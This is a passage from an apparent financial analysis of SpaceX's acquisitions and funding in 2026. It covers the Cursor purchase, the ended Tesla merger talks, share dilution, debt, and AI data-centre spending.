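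Ackman's argument that this buying power makes SpaceX more valuable is partly circular, because the buying power depends on a high share price. By the same logic, a falling share price would make acquisitions more expensive for SpaceX, which would lower its value further.

These predictions rested on one deal and two days of trading, which strongly suggested that SpaceX could afford more purchases but gave little reason to think it planned any. Neither Granda nor Madsen named a likely target. The best hint of further deals was the warning in SpaceX's June prospectus about new shares.

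Lazarus also wrote that, in theory, Cursor cost Musk almost nothing, because SpaceX's market value had risen by about $740 billion since the IPO, more than 12 times the purchase price. But shareholders would have had that gain without the deal, so it doesn't reduce what Cursor cost them.

### What SpaceX has bought since

The table covers June to early December 2026. It includes one purchase outside AI, because that deal also uses up SpaceX's means.

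| Status | Company or asset | Date | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | Anysphere | Signed 16 June, closed 14 August | $60 billion | SpaceX shares |
| Completed | Firetiger, by Cursor | Announced 13 August | None reported | None reported |
| Signed | Grain Management's radio licences (not AI) | October | $8 billion, reported | Undisclosed |
| Talks ended | Tesla | October to 7 December | None agreed | None agreed |

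On 13 August Cursor announced that Firetiger had joined it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The word "joined" doesn't make clear whether Cursor bought the whole business or mainly wanted its staff, as it did with Koala in 2025. A company that has agreed to be sold normally needs the buyer's consent to buy other companies, so SpaceX probably knew about this deal.

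If Cursor paid for Firetiger in Anysphere shares, Anysphere's other shareholders bore the cost, as they did for the late awards to employees. If it paid in cash, SpaceX acquired a company with slightly less money.

The Grain licences are for Starlink's phone service. The purchase still needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. Gerut took the $8 billion figure from the Wall Street Journal because the companies gave no price.

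SpaceX's $6.3 billion agreement with Reflection AI, a startup that develops open-source models, is a contract to sell the startup computing power, not an acquisition (Chen, 2026, *SpaceX expands AI infrastructure business with US$6.3 billion Reflection AI deal*).

SpaceX's share count helps rule out a large purchase that the press missed. The company had 13.18 billion shares on 28 July and issued 391 million for Anysphere in August, which makes 13.57 billion. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX counted 13.58 billion on 15 October. That leaves about 10 million shares, worth about $1.6 billion at the mid-October price, for everything else, including employees' awards. SpaceX may still have bought small companies with shares or cash, since a company worth almost $1.9 trillion doesn't have to announce every purchase of a few hundred million dollars.

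### The Tesla talks

In October, SpaceX and Tesla formed special committees to discuss a merger, though Musk said it wasn't certain (Moon, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, 2026). A special committee is a group of directors who negotiate for the other shareholders when a powerful person, here Musk, has an interest on both sides of a deal. The companies' filings still showed no agreed terms in early November (EconoTimes, *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*, 2026).

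The talks ended on 7 December because the committees could not agree on price and other terms. Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) put the estimated value of the combined company at $3.4 trillion. At SpaceX's share price on 30 November, it would account for about $1.9 trillion of that, leaving about $1.5 trillion for Tesla. If SpaceX had paid for Tesla with new shares at that price, it would have needed to issue about 11 billion, nearly doubling its share count. A 10% disagreement over Tesla's value would have amounted to $150 billion, two and a half times the price of Anysphere.

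The merger with Tesla would have brought SpaceX more AI work, since Tesla develops self-driving software and robots, but Tesla is still mainly a carmaker. SpaceX said afterwards that it would focus on its "stand-alone strategy", which doesn't rule out buying smaller AI companies.

### How the listing changed what SpaceX can afford

SpaceX didn't need a stock market listing to buy xAI, because Musk controlled both companies. An outside seller is more likely to insist on shares with a market price.

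SpaceX could also move quickly. Tunguz noted that it issued the Cursor shares under an exemption for private sales, so it didn't have to prepare the long registration document and shareholder papers that many share-based mergers require. That route suits a startup with a limited number of owners, but buying Tesla with shares would have taken much more paperwork because it has millions of owners.

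The IPO also made borrowing easier. Lenders can judge a listed company more easily because it publishes its accounts every quarter, and the money raised in an IPO gives them more protection because shareholders lose their investment first. SpaceX completed a $25 billion bond sale on 26 June, 11 days after the IPO closed. According to XTB, these were the company's first senior notes, and its total debt and finance leases were about $39.3 billion at the end of June.

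With the money from the bonds and the IPO, SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). It could have bought Anysphere for cash and had $40 billion left.

Paying in cash would have been risky because SpaceX was spending so fast. Peers calculated in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company used up $16 billion in the second quarter. At that rate, $100 billion would last about 19 months, and the $40 billion left after buying Anysphere would last less than eight. Borrowing the full price would also have been expensive. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, $60 billion of debt would cost $3 billion a year, slightly more than SpaceX's operating profit in the third quarter.

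### What limits further deals

Lazarus qualified her prediction by saying that Musk's advantage would last only "so long as the stock price stays high". But the price fell, and on 30 November the shares stood at $137.92, just 2% above the IPO price. Another $60 billion purchase at that price would take about 435 million new shares, compared with 266 million at the peak in June. Existing shareholders would again give up about 3% of the company.

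After such large swings, future sellers will probably also want a price fixed in dollars, as Anysphere's did.

Musk can pay for many companies in SpaceX shares without losing control. By the October share count, the Class B shares have about 87% of all votes, and they also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. SpaceX would have to issue another 45 billion Class A shares, more than three times all the shares it has now, before Class B fell to half of the votes.

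Granda thought this control "removes the last bit of friction". That is a fair description of the Cursor deal, where the seller was independent. In the Tesla talks, Musk was on both sides, which is why there were special committees, and the committees couldn't agree.

Competition authorities cleared the Cursor purchase within two months, but SpaceX was then a minor competitor in coding tools. It now owns one of the most popular tools, so the authorities would probably examine a second purchase in that market more closely. A bid for a large AI laboratory would raise another problem, because SpaceX rents computing power to several of its competitors.

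It is also unclear what problem another acquisition would solve. Cursor's share of the AI coding market fell from 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, while Anthropic's reached half, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX's $60 Billion Cursor Deal Comes With a Twist*, which cited CNBC and spending data from the financial software company Ramp. Those figures cover only Ramp's customers, who may not be typical. The Next Web described another threat, which is that large companies are moving to open-source harnesses that send work to cheaper models. Some of these companies claimed to have cut costs by 97%. Better and cheaper models would help SpaceX against both threats, and to build them it needs computing power more than a second coding tool.

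### Acquisitions and data centres compared

SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $463 million in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (2026). The company now spends more than that every three days.

| Period | AI capital spending | Share of SpaceX's total capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $12.7 billion | 61% |
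| January–March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 76% |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 86% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.4 billion | 84% |

The third-quarter figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI data centres and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. The $60 billion purchase of Anysphere was larger than that at the market price of SpaceX's shares, but smaller at Morningstar's much lower valuation of them.

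SpaceX pays for Anysphere once, but it pays for data centres every quarter. At the third-quarter rate, its AI capital spending since January will pass $60 billion in early 2027. Analysts expect SpaceX's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in the 2028 financial year, Gerut reported. If AI keeps its 84% share, AI spending will be about $165 billion that year, almost three times the price of Anysphere. The same analysts expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

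Data centres are therefore the larger bet, and the one that uses cash. They are also easier to put to another use. SpaceX can lease out chips that Grok doesn't need, but it has no similar way to recover the price of Anysphere if programmers abandon Cursor. Leases and similar contracts signed in the second quarter produced $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue that quarter and were worth $14.1 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE.

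That protection depends on demand from a few technology companies, some of which are building their own data centres. The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October that SpaceX's expansion needs customers outside the technology industry. EconoTimes found no figure in SpaceX's filing for revenue from such customers.
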